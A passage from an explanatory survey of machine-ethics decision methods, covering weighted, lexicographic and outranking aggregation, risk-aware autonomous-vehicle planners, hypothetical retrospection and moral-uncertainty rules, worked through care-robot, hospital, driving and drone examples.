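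That second verdict depends on the scores being coarse. Hal will certainly die without insulin, while taking it only endangers Carla. Badea allows finer numbers, so we could replace Carla's −1 and +1 with −0.5 and +0.5. The top layer then totals 0.5 for taking the insulin and −0.5 for leaving it, which reverses the verdict.

For the care robot, a top layer containing harm prevention and autonomy gives C a total of 1 and every other option 0. Benefit breaks the four-way tie, and the ranking is C, D, B, A, E. But a layered rule uses the next layer only to break exact ties. If B's score for preventing harm rose from −1 to −0.9, B would overtake D regardless of the difference in benefit between them.

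Badea reports that MARS could reproduce the preferred actions of several earlier systems once the user chose a suitable evaluation rule. This shows that MARS is flexible, but it isn't evidence that any particular layering is right, since a system with enough settings can match many different verdicts.

### Comparing whole plans

Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, apply lexicographic comparison to plans. They write each value as a statement about the whole course of a plan, such as "the robot never does anything dangerous", and assign it to a priority level. Two orderings are available at the first level where the plans differ:

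- The qualitative ordering prefers a plan if it satisfies everything the other plan satisfies and something more.
- The quantitative ordering prefers the plan that satisfies more values.

In one example, somebody is blocking a robot that delivers blood in a hospital. The robot can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound a loud horn, which is annoying and, near an operating theatre, dangerous. Avoiding danger has first priority. If avoiding annoyance comes second and the robot's delivery goals third, the robot asks the person to move. For an urgent delivery, the hospital can move the delivery goals to second place, and the robot uses the horn. Near an operating theatre it still asks, because avoiding danger remains first.

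One advantage of Grandi and colleagues' system is that a single value or set of values always explains why one plan ranked above another. Comparing two plans is also computationally easy, although checking that no better plan exists can be extremely hard. Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their system is less suited to values that plans can satisfy to different degrees.

The care robot example illustrates this limitation. Suppose an option satisfies a criterion if it scores at least 0, and all three criteria have the same priority. C satisfies all three, B satisfies benefit and autonomy, D satisfies harm prevention and benefit, and A and E satisfy only autonomy. C ranks first on both orderings. B and D tie on the quantitative ordering because each satisfies two criteria, but they are incomparable on the qualitative one. A and E tie on both orderings because the cut-off treats benefit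 scores of −1 and −2 the same.

### Labels instead of numbers

Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2023), in *Building rankings encompassing multiple criteria to support qualitative decision-making*, express degrees with labels such as "high promotion" and "demotion" . Their rule, multi-criteria lex-cel, starts with the most important group of criteria and compares options by the number of strongest positive labels minus the number of strongest negative ones. If two options tie, it compares them on the next strongest labels, and it moves to the next group of criteria only if they tie on all the labels.

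We can treat the robot's ±2 scores as strong labels and its ±1 scores as weak ones, with all three criteria in one group.

| Option | Strong labels, net | Weak labels, net |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | −1 |
| E | −1 | 0 |

The ranking is C, D, B, A, E, the same as for equal weights. The two rules would rank the options differently if D's autonomy score improved from −2 to −1. C and D would then tie with an equally weighted sum of 2, but lex-cel would put D first because D has a strong positive label that nothing cancels. Under lex-cel, no number of weak labels can make up for one strong label. The rule also assumes that one strong promotion exactly cancels one strong demotion, which an ordinal scale does not establish.

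Serramia and colleagues illustrate their method with rules for hospital admission, where the right to life ranks above austerity. Lex-cel admits everybody. A method based on numerical utilities admits only the young, because treating everybody costs so much. A method that records only whether a rule promotes a value, ignoring demotion and degree, admits the young and turns away the elderly.

They conclude that labels are simpler to define than numbers and less prone to bias. Their case against binary labels is convincing, since a system that can't record harm can't take it into account, but their case against numbers is weaker. In the example, admitting everybody scores 1 for the right to life and −1 for austerity, while admitting the young scores 0.7 and −0.2. A plain weighted sum ranks admitting everybody higher once the right to life weighs more than 2⅔ times as much as austerity. The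 bad result can therefore come from giving the right to life too little weight, which a designer could correct without giving up numbers.

### Weights from experts and from data

If a system uses weights, someone has to supply them. In *Toward a rational and ethical sociotechnical system of autonomous vehicles*, Dubljevic, List and colleagues (2021) asked 19 experts to weigh 13 possible harms and 8 possible benefits of self-driving cars. The options were public policies rather than driving manoeuvres: keep the present system, allow the cars without regulation, allow regulated private ownership, or allow only regulated commercial fleets.

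Regulated fleets had the lowest weighted total of harms and the highest weighted total of benefits, slightly ahead of regulated private ownership. They therefore rank first regardless of how much harm counts against benefit, although their rank still depends on the weights within each group. The experts gave similar results on 4-point and 10-point scales, but this is a weak check on the scale because they saw the first results before giving the second. Most of the experts were also co-authors of the study.

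Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, try to derive weights from simulations when asking a person about every case would take too long. They compare two invented scenarios for testing a weapon system. The first averages 15 for protecting friendly forces and 4 for proportionate use of force; the second averages 8 and 10. Their three methods use the variance of each score across simulated situations.

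| Method | Weight of protection | Weight of proportionality | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the variances | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Distance from an expert's expectations | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Entropy compared with other attributes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.50 | 9.00 |

The second method reverses the ranking. The first scenario ranks highest only if protection has more than 6/13 (about 46%) of the weight, so two of the methods are close to the threshold.

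The entropy method also seems to reverse the intended weighting. Akay and colleagues want to give less weight to an attribute whose variance is similar in every scenario, because it does little to distinguish the scenarios. But entropy is highest when the variances are equal, so their formula gives such an attribute more weight. If we use 1 minus the entropy (in bits) instead, protection gets a weight of about 0.38 and the second scenario ranks first.

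A correct formula would still measure how informative an attribute is, which may differ from its moral importance. If casualties are high in every simulation, they don't help to choose between the simulated options, but they are no less important morally. Akay and colleagues partly accept this point by assuming that a person has already built moral importance into the scores. On that assumption, the data cannot replace moral judgment, because somebody has to use it to set the scales.

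### Putting a price on autonomy

A nurse might object to combining the criteria at all, because no amount of medical benefit can make up for overriding a patient's right to refuse. Values with no common scale are called incommensurable, and a weighted sum seems to force them onto one.

Bontempi (2025), in *Ethics2vec*, replies that anyone who endorses a machine's decisions has already accepted some weights. Suppose the robot alerts the nurse whenever its estimate of the danger passes a threshold. If the threshold minimises the expected cost of errors, then at that threshold:

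(cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a missed danger) = slope × (share of dangerous cases) / (share of safe cases)

The slope is the extra percentage of dangerous cases caught for each extra percentage point of safe cases that trigger an alarm. Suppose 100 of 1,000 refused doses are dangerous, and lowering the threshold slightly would catch another 3% of the dangerous cases (3 cases) but trigger false alarms for another 1% of the safe ones (9 cases). A ward that considers the present threshold exactly right is treating one missed danger as equal to three false alarms. Bontempi tested the method on 20 simulated agents and could recover the relative weights they were designed to give the two errors.

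The argument assumes that the ward's values take the form of a weighted sum, which is part of what the nurse denies. With non-negative weights, B can even tie for first place only if preventing harm has zero weight. But if the ward chose B from the robot's list, it would be absurd to conclude that the ward doesn't care about harm. People may also put up with a machine's behaviour without endorsing it, for example because the hospital has only one robot.

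Outranking methods such as ELECTRE I avoid a fixed rate of exchange between criteria. Bouyssou explains that the weights in ELECTRE I are like numbers of votes, and do not measure how much of one criterion would make up for a loss on another. Some trade-offs remain, however. The ward that sets the veto at 3 accepts a two-point loss of autonomy if the other criteria favour the option.

A lexicographic rule that puts autonomy first rules out all such exchanges. But it also ranks E above B, so the patient would gain a little autonomy and miss a dose that nobody records. The nurse's objection is therefore strongest against a single rate of exchange that applies however badly an option treats the patient. A veto addresses that objection while still letting the robot weigh smaller losses.

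### Testing a ranking

Bouyssou argues that searching for the "true" weights or veto thresholds makes little sense, because decision makers' preferences are often only partly formed. A designer should instead find out which conclusions hold across all reasonable settings.

For a weighted sum, we can keep the weights of harm prevention and benefit at 1 and vary the weight of autonomy.

| Weight of autonomy | Winner |
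|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | D |
| Between 0.5 and 2.5 | C |
| Above 2.5 | A |

C's first place is fairly secure, since the ward would have to halve the weight of autonomy or multiply it by 2.5 to change the winner. Second place is less secure, because B overtakes D once the weight of autonomy passes 1⅓. If we vary all three weights at once and count every division of the total weight equally, C wins in about 47% of cases, D in 33% and A in 20%. These shares describe the table rather than the probability that each option is right, because some of the weightings may be morally unreasonable.

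The staff can narrow the range by making simple comparisons. If they agree that C is better than D, for instance, preventing harm must weigh less than twice as much as autonomy, and the designer can discard every weighting that breaks this limit.

In ELECTRE I, the veto matters more than small changes to the weights, which often make no difference. For example, with a required majority of 0.6, weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 give the same results as equal weights, because in both cases any two criteria form a majority and no single criterion does.

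| Smallest gap that triggers a veto | What changes |
|---|---|
| 5, or no veto | D outranks both A and B |
| 4 | D outranks B but is incomparable with A |
| 3 | D is incomparable with both A and B |
| 2 | C outranks D but D no longer outranks C, and C is incomparable with A |
| 1 | All four options are incomparable |

At every setting, C outranks any option that outranks it. How D ranks against B depends on whether the condition allows a gap of exactly 3. Bouyssou's article states this condition in two ways, only one of which allows such a gap, so the designer should state which version the robot uses.

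To choose the veto threshold, Bouyssou suggests asking about an imaginary option that is better than its rival on every criterion except one, where it is among the worst and the rival is among the best. If the staff would accept it anyway, that criterion needs no veto. If they wouldn't, the designer narrows the gap until they do, and sets the veto threshold just above that gap. The staff can answer by considering concrete situations, such as calling the nurse against the patient's express wishes, without thinking in points.

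The last test is whether the ranking stays the same when the scales change. The weighted sum fails this test because stretching +2 to +5 puts D ahead of C. Both lexicographic rankings stay the same. Without evidence about the sizes of the steps, the robot should report that C and D are both defensible, and that the choice depends on how much worse it is to override a refusal than to delay a call by half an hour.

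## Representing partial and uncertain outcomes

The aggregation rules in the last section treated each of the care robot's scores as settled. In practice, a reminder may not persuade the patient, and the robot may fulfil a duty only in part. A single number for an option can then mix up three quantities: how strong a duty is, how far the option fulfils it, and how likely that result is.

Suppose a delivery robot has a duty to bring ten doses of medicine to a ward, and one of its plans is scored 0.4. The number could mean that the duty is fairly weak, that the plan will certainly deliver four doses, or that the plan has a 40% chance of delivering all ten. If the duty is weak, the robot might turn to something more important. If the plan delivers only four doses, the robot needs to carry more. If the plan is unreliable, the robot needs a better route.

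### Giving credit for part of a duty

A fulfilment function turns a result into a number from 0 (not fulfilled) to 1 (fulfilled). Suppose a safe plan delivers eight doses for certain, while a risky plan delivers either ten or four with equal chance. Three simple functions rank the plans differently.

| Fulfilment function | Safe plan | Risky plan |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional: the share of the ten doses delivered | 0.8 | 0.7 |
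| All or nothing: 1 for ten doses, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Threshold: 1 for at least seven doses, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The right function depends on how the doses will be used. Proportional credit fits if each dose goes to a different patient. All-or-nothing credit fits if the ten doses form one course of treatment that is useless when incomplete. The threshold fits if seven doses will last until the next delivery.

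The designer should apply the function to each possible result and then average the scores. The risky plan delivers seven doses on average, so applying the threshold to that average would give the plan a full score, even though the ward would get only four doses half the time.

The strength of the duty (its degree of obligation) matters once it conflicts with another duty. Suppose the duty to deliver has strength 10, and only the risky plan lets the robot keep a promise to be back by noon. With proportional credit, the safe plan scores 8 for the delivery and the risky plan scores 7, so the risky plan has the higher total if the promise has a strength of more than 1.

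### Strict rules and small risks

Under all-or-nothing credit, a plan still earns something for a chance of success, but under a strict prohibition it may not. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* includes a theory on which an action is wrong if it has any chance of breaking the law. If the care robot applied the same standard to harming a patient, it would reject all five of its options, since even calling the nurse at once might draw her away from someone in greater danger. Self-driving cars have the same difficulty. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, note that a car must accept some risk of collision or it will suffer from the "freezing robot problem".

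The usual remedy is to forbid an action only if the probability of a violation exceeds a cut-off. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, point out that the right cut-off is open to debate. Allowing more risk when the benefits are greater could turn the rule into an elaborate form of the utilitarianism it was meant to oppose.

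A cut-off for single acts also lets small risks add up. If the limit is 1% and a robot does something each night that has a 0.9% chance of causing serious harm, every act passes. Over 100 nights, the chance of at least one serious harm is 1 − 0.991¹⁰⁰, or about 60%. To keep the total risk below 1%, the robot would have to hold each night's risk to about 0.01%. The hospital would also have to decide which acts to count together, because twenty such robots would reach the same total risk in five nights.

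### Looking back from each possible outcome

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a different way to judge risky choices, called hypothetical retrospection. The decision maker imagines looking back from each possible outcome and asks whether the choice was defensible given what they knew at the time, so a choice can be defensible even if it turns out badly.

Kolker and colleagues turned this idea into a program, which works as follows.

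1. List each option's possible histories and their probabilities.
2. For each history, state the argument that it was acceptable to choose the option that led there.
3. Under each moral theory, compare this argument with the arguments for other options. A rival argument "attacks" it if the rival history turned out better and the rival option also had better prospects when the choice was made.
4. Add the probabilities of an option's attacked histories to get its non-acceptability, and choose the option with the least.

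Their introductory case, from Hansson, is a choice between taking an apple and tossing a coin. Heads wins a holiday in Hawaii, and tails wins nothing.

| History | Probability | Does an argument attack it? |
|---|---|---|
| Take the apple | 1 | Yes: winning the holiday is better, and tossing offered a good chance of it |
| Toss and win | 0.5 | No: nothing turned out better |
| Toss and lose | 0.5 | No: the apple would have been better, but tossing had better prospects |

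Taking the apple has a non-acceptability of 1 and tossing has 0, so the program tosses the coin.

Kolker and colleagues avoid saying how many apples a holiday is worth by putting the holiday in a higher class than apples and letting any gain in the higher class outweigh every gain in the lower one. They acknowledge the drawback that the program would give up a lifetime's supply of apples for a tiny chance of the holiday.

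If we add a rule against gambling, the result depends on how attacks are counted. The apple's argument now attacks both histories of the toss, and winning the holiday still attacks the apple, so both options have a non-acceptability of 1. But in the algorithm that Kolker and colleagues print, opposing attacks between the same pair of histories cancel out. Tossing then scores 0.5 and the apple 0, so the apple is preferred.

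### What the library test shows

Kolker and colleagues tested the program on an invented case. A student who has left revision until the night before a test asks an automated library for help. The system knows that all the other students have borrowed the same book, but recommending it would use their data without consent. The recommendation would raise the student's chance of passing from 30% to 54%, with a 5% chance that the other students will find out.

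If only passing matters, the program recommends the book, because ignoring it has a non-acceptability of 0.7. It still recommends the book if discovery is as bad as passing is good. If discovery is five times as bad, the expected value of recommending falls to 0.29, just below the 0.30 for ignoring the book, so the program ignores it. The program also ignores the book if the designer counts only passing but adds a rule against misusing data, because every history of recommending is then open to attack, while the non-acceptability of ignoring the book stays at 0.7.

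These answers are sensible, but the test has only one case and no comparison with human judges or other methods. With a single numerical measure of value, the method chooses the same option as expected utility, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability. No argument can attack the option with the highest expected utility, because no other option has better prospects. Every option with a lower expected utility has at least one outcome worse than the best outcome of the top option, so an argument can attack it. The method can choose differently from expected utility only when there are several theories or classes of value.

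Suppose one theory gives the two delivery plans proportional credit for doses, and another says that the robot promised all ten and must not break its promise. The safe plan's non-acceptability is 1 because it is certain to break the promise, while the risky plan has only a 50% chance of doing so. The risky plan is open to attack only when it delivers four doses, so its non-acceptability is 0.5 and it is selected.

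It would also win if its bad result were no doses at all. Like a ranking by credence, non-acceptability does not account for how serious a wrong would be. A designer who cares about the size of a failure should report the worst result as well as non-acceptability.

### From single choices to plans

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* extends the method from single choices to policies. A history is now a sequence of states and actions, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The method therefore accounts for accumulating risk, at least within one plan. In a small version of the insulin dilemma described earlier, Hal has a 40% chance of surviving each hour without insulin, so the program calculates a 16% chance that he survives two hours.

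The main experiment divides the 200 minutes until Hal's next supply into ten-minute steps. At each step, Hal has a 60% chance of dying without insulin, and Carla has a 10% chance of dying if he has taken hers. Hal also has a 20% chance of being arrested on the way to Carla's house. The program compares policies under theories that the designer can rank equally or in order of priority.

| Moral theories | Chosen policy | Non-acceptability |
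|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare, ranked equally | Take the insulin | 0.109 |
| Hal's welfare first | Take the insulin | 0 |
| Carla's welfare first | Wait | 0 |
| Both equally, plus a rule against any stealing | Take the insulin | 0.237 |

Hal still steals under a rule that forbids any chance of stealing. The rule adds 0.128 to the policy's non-acceptability, the chance that Hal survives two steps and avoids arrest (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8). So the rule seems to apply only in histories where Hal lives long enough to break it. A designer who wants the prohibition to be absolute has to rank it above the other theories.

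Another run allowed stealing if Hal left Carla compensation, and the non-acceptability was 0.147, down from 0.237. The two runs don't isolate the effect of compensation, because the results list this run as also ranking Carla's welfare below Hal's. That ranking alone reduces the figure from 0.109 to 0 when there is no rule about stealing.

The paper describes non-acceptability as a probability, but its formula is:

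N(π) = sum over histories h of P(h) × (number of attacks on h)

Here π is the policy and P(h) is the probability of a history. A history with probability 0.5 and three attacks contributes 1.5, so the total can exceed 1. It can also rise just because the list contains more rival policies. Counting each attacked history once would avoid this.

Because the number of histories can grow exponentially with the length of the plan, driving requires a faster method, and the paper recommends this one for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

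### Choosing whom to protect in a crash

Ethical Valence Theory is a method for choosing what a self-driving car does when it cannot avoid a collision. In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) give every road user a claim not to be harmed, and the claim is stronger when the likely injury is worse. Each person also has a "valence", which ranks how much priority society would give their claim. A "moral profile" determines how the car balances the claims of its passengers against those of people outside.

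The car estimates harm as a person's change in speed on impact multiplied by a constant for their vulnerability. It then averages harm over the paths a manoeuvre might lead to, usually giving the intended path a probability of 0.8 and each neighbouring path 0.1. Harm counts as severe when the change in speed exceeds a threshold, such as 6.94 metres per second for a pedestrian or 7.78 for people in a car that crashes head-on.

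Evans and colleagues describe two profiles:

- **Risk-averse altruism** protects the person with the highest valence unless this would put the passengers at severe risk.
- **Threshold egoism** protects the passengers unless this would put somebody with a higher valence at severe risk.

In their example, the car must hit an oncoming car, a young pedestrian or a wall. The pedestrian has the highest valence.

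| Car's speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| 7.5 m/s | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed, hitting the wall would put the passengers at severe risk, so the altruistic profile switches to protecting them. The passengers' expected harm is 2.46 if the car steers at the pedestrian, 7.02 if it steers at the oncoming car and 12.64 if it steers at the wall. The egoistic profile switches to protecting the pedestrian, whose risk is also severe. A buyer who chose "altruism" to protect children would get the opposite in the faster crash.

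The switch is also abrupt. If the change in speed at the wall rose from 7.7 to 7.8 metres per second, the altruistic car would turn from the wall towards the child. The harm estimates are graded, but the profile uses a cut-off to decide whose harm to minimise. Evans and colleagues accept that many compromises between the two groups are possible, and offer these profiles as illustrations rather than recommendations.

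Valences are more controversial than harm estimates. The example ranks people partly by age, although a German ethics commission has ruled out distinctions by age, gender or physical condition. Evans and colleagues suggest that broader categories, such as cyclist and pedestrian, might be acceptable. Age can also affect how badly a crash injures someone, so a designer who includes it in both the claim and the valence risks counting it twice.

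### Spreading risk in ordinary traffic

Most driving decisions involve small risks rather than unavoidable crashes. A car passing between a truck and a cyclist shifts risk from one person to another whenever it moves sideways. The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues generates many possible paths, estimates the risk each one poses to every road user, and picks the path with the best score.

Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm:

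R = p × H

A neural network predicts how other road users will move, which gives p. A model based on US crash records gives H, the probability of a serious injury. The model accounts for speed, mass, the angle and place of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. Each person's risk on a path is the highest value that p × H reaches along it.

The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. If no path falls within this limit, the planner may still choose one above it, so the car always has an option, which it might not have under a strict cut-off. The planner then considers only risk and ignores comfort and travel time.

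Four terms make up the cost of risk:

- J_B, the "Bayes" term, is the average risk across all n road users.
- J_E, the equality term, is the average difference in risk between two road users.
- J_M, the maximin term, is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
- J_R, the responsibility term, is the sum of each person's risk multiplied by their share of responsibility for it, for example because they broke a traffic rule.

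The total is:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

The weights w set the importance of each term. The minus sign means the car gives less weight to risks that people have brought on themselves. Geisslinger and colleagues say the car will never try to increase those risks for no benefit, but their formula doesn't guarantee this. With four road users, a person's risk R adds R/4 to the Bayes term. If that person is half responsible, the last term subtracts R/2, so together the two terms reward the car for endangering them. Dividing J_R by n as well would fix the problem.

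Equal weights don't give the principles equal influence, because the maximin term, J_M, has a different scale from the others. Risks in traffic are usually close to zero because collisions are unlikely, but J_M leaves out probability. For a possible harm of 0.5, γ would have to be about 10 to bring J_M down to 0.001.

The equality term can favour a dominated path. Suppose two people face risks of 0.01 and 0.03 on one path and both face a risk of 0.03 on another, and the greatest possible harm is the same on both paths. With equal weights, the Bayes and equality terms add up to 0.04 for the first path and 0.03 for the second. The planner would choose the second, which is worse for one person and better for nobody. It would do so whenever the equality term has more than half the weight of the Bayes term.

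### Does the planner protect other people?

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner, with equal weights, against a "selfish" planner that considers only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignores risk. They ran all three planners in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the car faced about the same risk with the ethical planner as with the selfish one, while other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much less.

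The simulated accidents supported this less clearly. Total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the difference from the main comparison to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The accidents are the more independent check, because the main comparison uses the same risk estimates that the planner minimises. The other vehicles followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so the researchers left out the responsibility term.

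Geisslinger (2024) used an online survey to choose the weights in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*. In each of nine questions, participants chose between two ways of distributing risk. The average weights of the 247 people in the analysis were 53.5% for the Bayes principle, 34.7% for maximin and 11.7% for equality. With these weights, the planner would reject the dominated path in the example above.

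For about 81% of participants, some set of weights fitted all nine answers, compared with about 7% for random answers. This is good evidence that the three principles describe how people answered, but weaker evidence for the average weights, because individuals differed widely and the sample was mostly young, male and German. The survey questions also used differences of 0.1 to 0.5 in the cost terms, far larger than most differences in traffic.

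Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticised how the planner uses ethical principles. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, summarise the objection that the planner takes some principles out of context and that they can directly oppose one another.

Tolksdorf and colleagues also criticise the planner for estimating everyone's risk from the car's point of view. When a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, its path is available to the planner, but the other driver doesn't know it, so the manoeuvre can be riskier from the other driver's position. They built a planner that can minimise the car's estimate of risk, the estimates from other road users' positions, or the average of the two.

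In 683 simulated scenarios, using the average instead of the car's own estimate raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. Considering only the other road users did worst overall, because it put the car at much higher risk without consistently making the others much safer than using the average did.

The researchers set by hand how uncertain other road users were about the car's movements, because models that could estimate this are still at an early stage. When they set the uncertainty low in a merging scenario, the car accelerated into a narrow gap. At the moderate and high settings, it slowed down and waited for a wider one.

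## Combining the gradings of several moral theories or people

A hospital may know how likely each outcome is but be unsure which moral theory to use to grade them. Its nurses may also grade the same options differently. In either case, the care robot has several gradings and must give one answer. The rules it can use to combine them depend on whether the gradings are verdicts such as "permitted", rankings, or numbers on a scale shared by all the theories or people.

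### Uncertainty between two theories

Suppose the hospital's ethicist has a credence of 0.6 in the theory that only preventing harm matters, and 0.4 in the theory that only autonomy matters. These credences differ from criteria weights because they leave open whether autonomy is the only thing that matters or doesn't matter at all, whereas a weight of 0.4 would mean that it certainly matters to some extent.

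The simplest rule is to follow the most credible theory. It needs only that theory's top-ranked option, which is D (call the nurse now). But it ignores the ethicist's other beliefs, including the 40% chance that D is the worst option available. Its choice also depends on how we count theories. If we split the harm-only theory into two versions, one covering physical harm and the other also covering distress, and the ethicist gives each a credence of 0.3, the autonomy-only theory becomes the most credible. The robot then chooses A (accept and record), even if both harm theories rank A last.

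The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord defend a rule that listens to every theory, which is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours choosing it. The rule multiplies each theory's score for an option by the credence in that theory and adds the results:

EC(x) = (credence in harm-only) × (harm score of x) + (credence in autonomy-only) × (autonomy score of x)

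The main argument for it is an analogy with uncertainty about facts. If a 40% chance of injuring somebody should affect what we do, a 40% chance of seriously wronging somebody should too.

Some theories only rank options, so they provide no numbers to multiply by our credences. For these, MacAskill proposes a voting method called the Borda rule. Under each theory, an option gets one point for every option ranked below it. We then multiply these points by our credence in the theory and add up each option's results across theories.

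| Option | Harm-only score | Autonomy-only score | Expected choiceworthiness | Weighted Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Accept and record | −2 | +2 | −0.4 | 1.2 |
| B. Remind, then accept | −1 | +1 | −0.2 | 1.4 |
| C. Remind, then report | +1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| D. Call now | +2 | −2 | 0.4 | 1.8 |

Expected choiceworthiness selects C, and Borda selects D. They disagree because moving from C to D gains one point for harm and loses two for autonomy, but in the rankings it is one place up for harm and one place down for autonomy. Borda counts only places, so it treats the two changes as equal in size, and D wins because the harm-only theory has the higher credence.

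Borda is also sensitive to options that nobody should choose. Suppose we add "remind every two minutes for half an hour, then accept", with a score of 0 for harm and −1 for autonomy. C scores better on both. But the new option ranks between C and D for autonomy, so C gains a point there that D doesn't. C now has 2.6 weighted points and D has 2.4, so C wins. The new option doesn't change the expected choiceworthiness of C or D.

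### Comparing units between theories

A more basic difficulty with expected choiceworthiness is that it requires a way to compare a point of harm on one theory with a point of autonomy on the other, and neither theory provides one. On an interval scale, doubling all of a theory's scores leaves its judgments unchanged. But doubling the harm scores gives C an expected choiceworthiness of 1.2 and D one of 1.6, so D now ranks above C.

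One proposal is to base a common unit on a value the theories share. Suppose one theory counts harm to the patient and another also counts harm to visitors. Both assess harm to the patient in the same way, so we can use how much worse a missed dose is for the patient as the unit for both. This works well for theories that overlap, but not for the harm-only and autonomy-only theories, which have no value in common.

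Another proposal is to rescale the theories so that each has equal influence. Ted Lockhart suggested making the distance between the best and worst options the same under every theory. MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to equalise the variance, which also takes account of the options in between. In the robot's case both methods select C, and doubling the harm scores doesn't change this because the rescaling undoes the doubling.

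If we calculate equal say from the options on the list, adding a dominated option can change which of the others wins. Suppose we add "restrain the patient and give the dose", which scores +1 for harm and −6 for autonomy. The autonomy scores now span eight points instead of four, so Lockhart's method halves their influence relative to harm, and D beats C. Equalising the variance has the same result. In both cases, autonomy gets less weight because the list includes an option that severely violates it. Fixing the scales on a standard set of cases, before anyone lists tonight's options, would prevent this.

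Theories also may not deserve equal influence in every case. A theory on which little is at stake tonight should perhaps have little influence, but rescaling removes the information about stakes. Without rescaling, though, a theory with extreme scores can dominate even if it has little credence. If the ethicist gave 1% credence to a theory that scores D at −1,000, that theory would lower D's expected choiceworthiness by about 10 points and far outweigh the other two theories.

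A designer may not need an exact exchange rate. C has the highest expected choiceworthiness as long as one point of harm is worth between 4/9 and 4/3 of a point of autonomy, so the robot can choose C if the ethicist thinks the rate lies in that range. No exchange rate makes B win, for the same reason that no set of criteria weights could select it alone.

### When theories give only verdicts

Many moral principles simply permit or forbid each option, so each principle defines a set of permitted options. We can combine these sets by taking their intersection, which contains the options that every principle permits, or their union, which contains those that at least one permits.

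Suppose a harm principle permits options with a harm score of at least 0, and an autonomy principle permits options with an autonomy score of at least 0. The first permits C and D, and the second permits A, B and C. The intersection is C alone, while the union contains all four options and gives the robot no guidance. If the harm principle required a score of +2, it would permit only D, and the intersection would be empty. Extra principles can only shrink the intersection and enlarge the union, so a cautious designer who keeps adding safeguards may leave the robot with no permitted options under the intersection rule.

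When principles conflict, a robot can apply the highest-ranked one first and skip any lower one that would eliminate every remaining option. In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) sort principles into ranked classes, with ties allowed within a class. Their example is a care robot that has enough battery to resuscitate the patient in front of it but not to get back to its charger afterwards. If other patients are likely to need resuscitation later, maximising expected utility could send the robot away to recharge. Baum and colleagues think explicit constraints should rule this out, partly because nobody would trust a robot that left a dying patient. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a utility calculation could include the loss of trust, as they concede for a machine capable of full moral reasoning. Their case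 for constraints rests more on people wanting guarantees in advance.

*Embedded ethics* (Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, 2018) presents formal models of three ethical frameworks that classify a decision as acceptable, unacceptable or undetermined. The consequentialist model compares the good and bad effects of the decisions. In the deontological model, the verdict depends only on whether the decision itself is good, neutral or bad. In the third model, the doctrine of double effect, a decision is acceptable if it isn't bad in itself, its bad effects are not the means to its good ones, and the bad effects are proportionate to the good.

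They tested the models on a military drone on its way to destroy a missile launcher threatening a munitions factory. A missile is heading for a supply shed near civilians. The drone can block the missile, which would destroy the drone, or carry on to the launcher and let the civilians be harmed. The table also includes the verdicts on two trolley cases from *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, by Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier.

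| Decision | Consequentialist | Deontological | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the trolley towards one person | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Leave the switch alone | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Push a man off the bridge | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Don't push him | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Drone blocks the missile | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
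| Drone continues to the launcher | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Depends on the test of proportion |

Only the switch case has a decision that all three frameworks accept, so the intersection of their accepted decisions is empty in the bridge and missile cases. The union contains both decisions in all three cases. Counting how many frameworks accept each decision gives a tie in the bridge case. In the missile case, the count either favours blocking the missile by two to one or is tied at two each.

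Blocking the missile fails under the doctrine of double effect because the drone's destruction is the means of saving the civilians. The doctrine therefore forbids a machine to sacrifice itself, which Bonnemains and colleagues doubt is right. The verdict on continuing depends on how we compare several effects at once. They assume that harm to the civilians is proportionate to saving the factory but not to saving the drone. Continuing passes if each bad effect needs to be proportionate to only one good effect, but fails if every good effect needs a bad effect proportionate to it. It fails the second test partly because the drone survives, so an extra benefit can make a decision unacceptable on that test.

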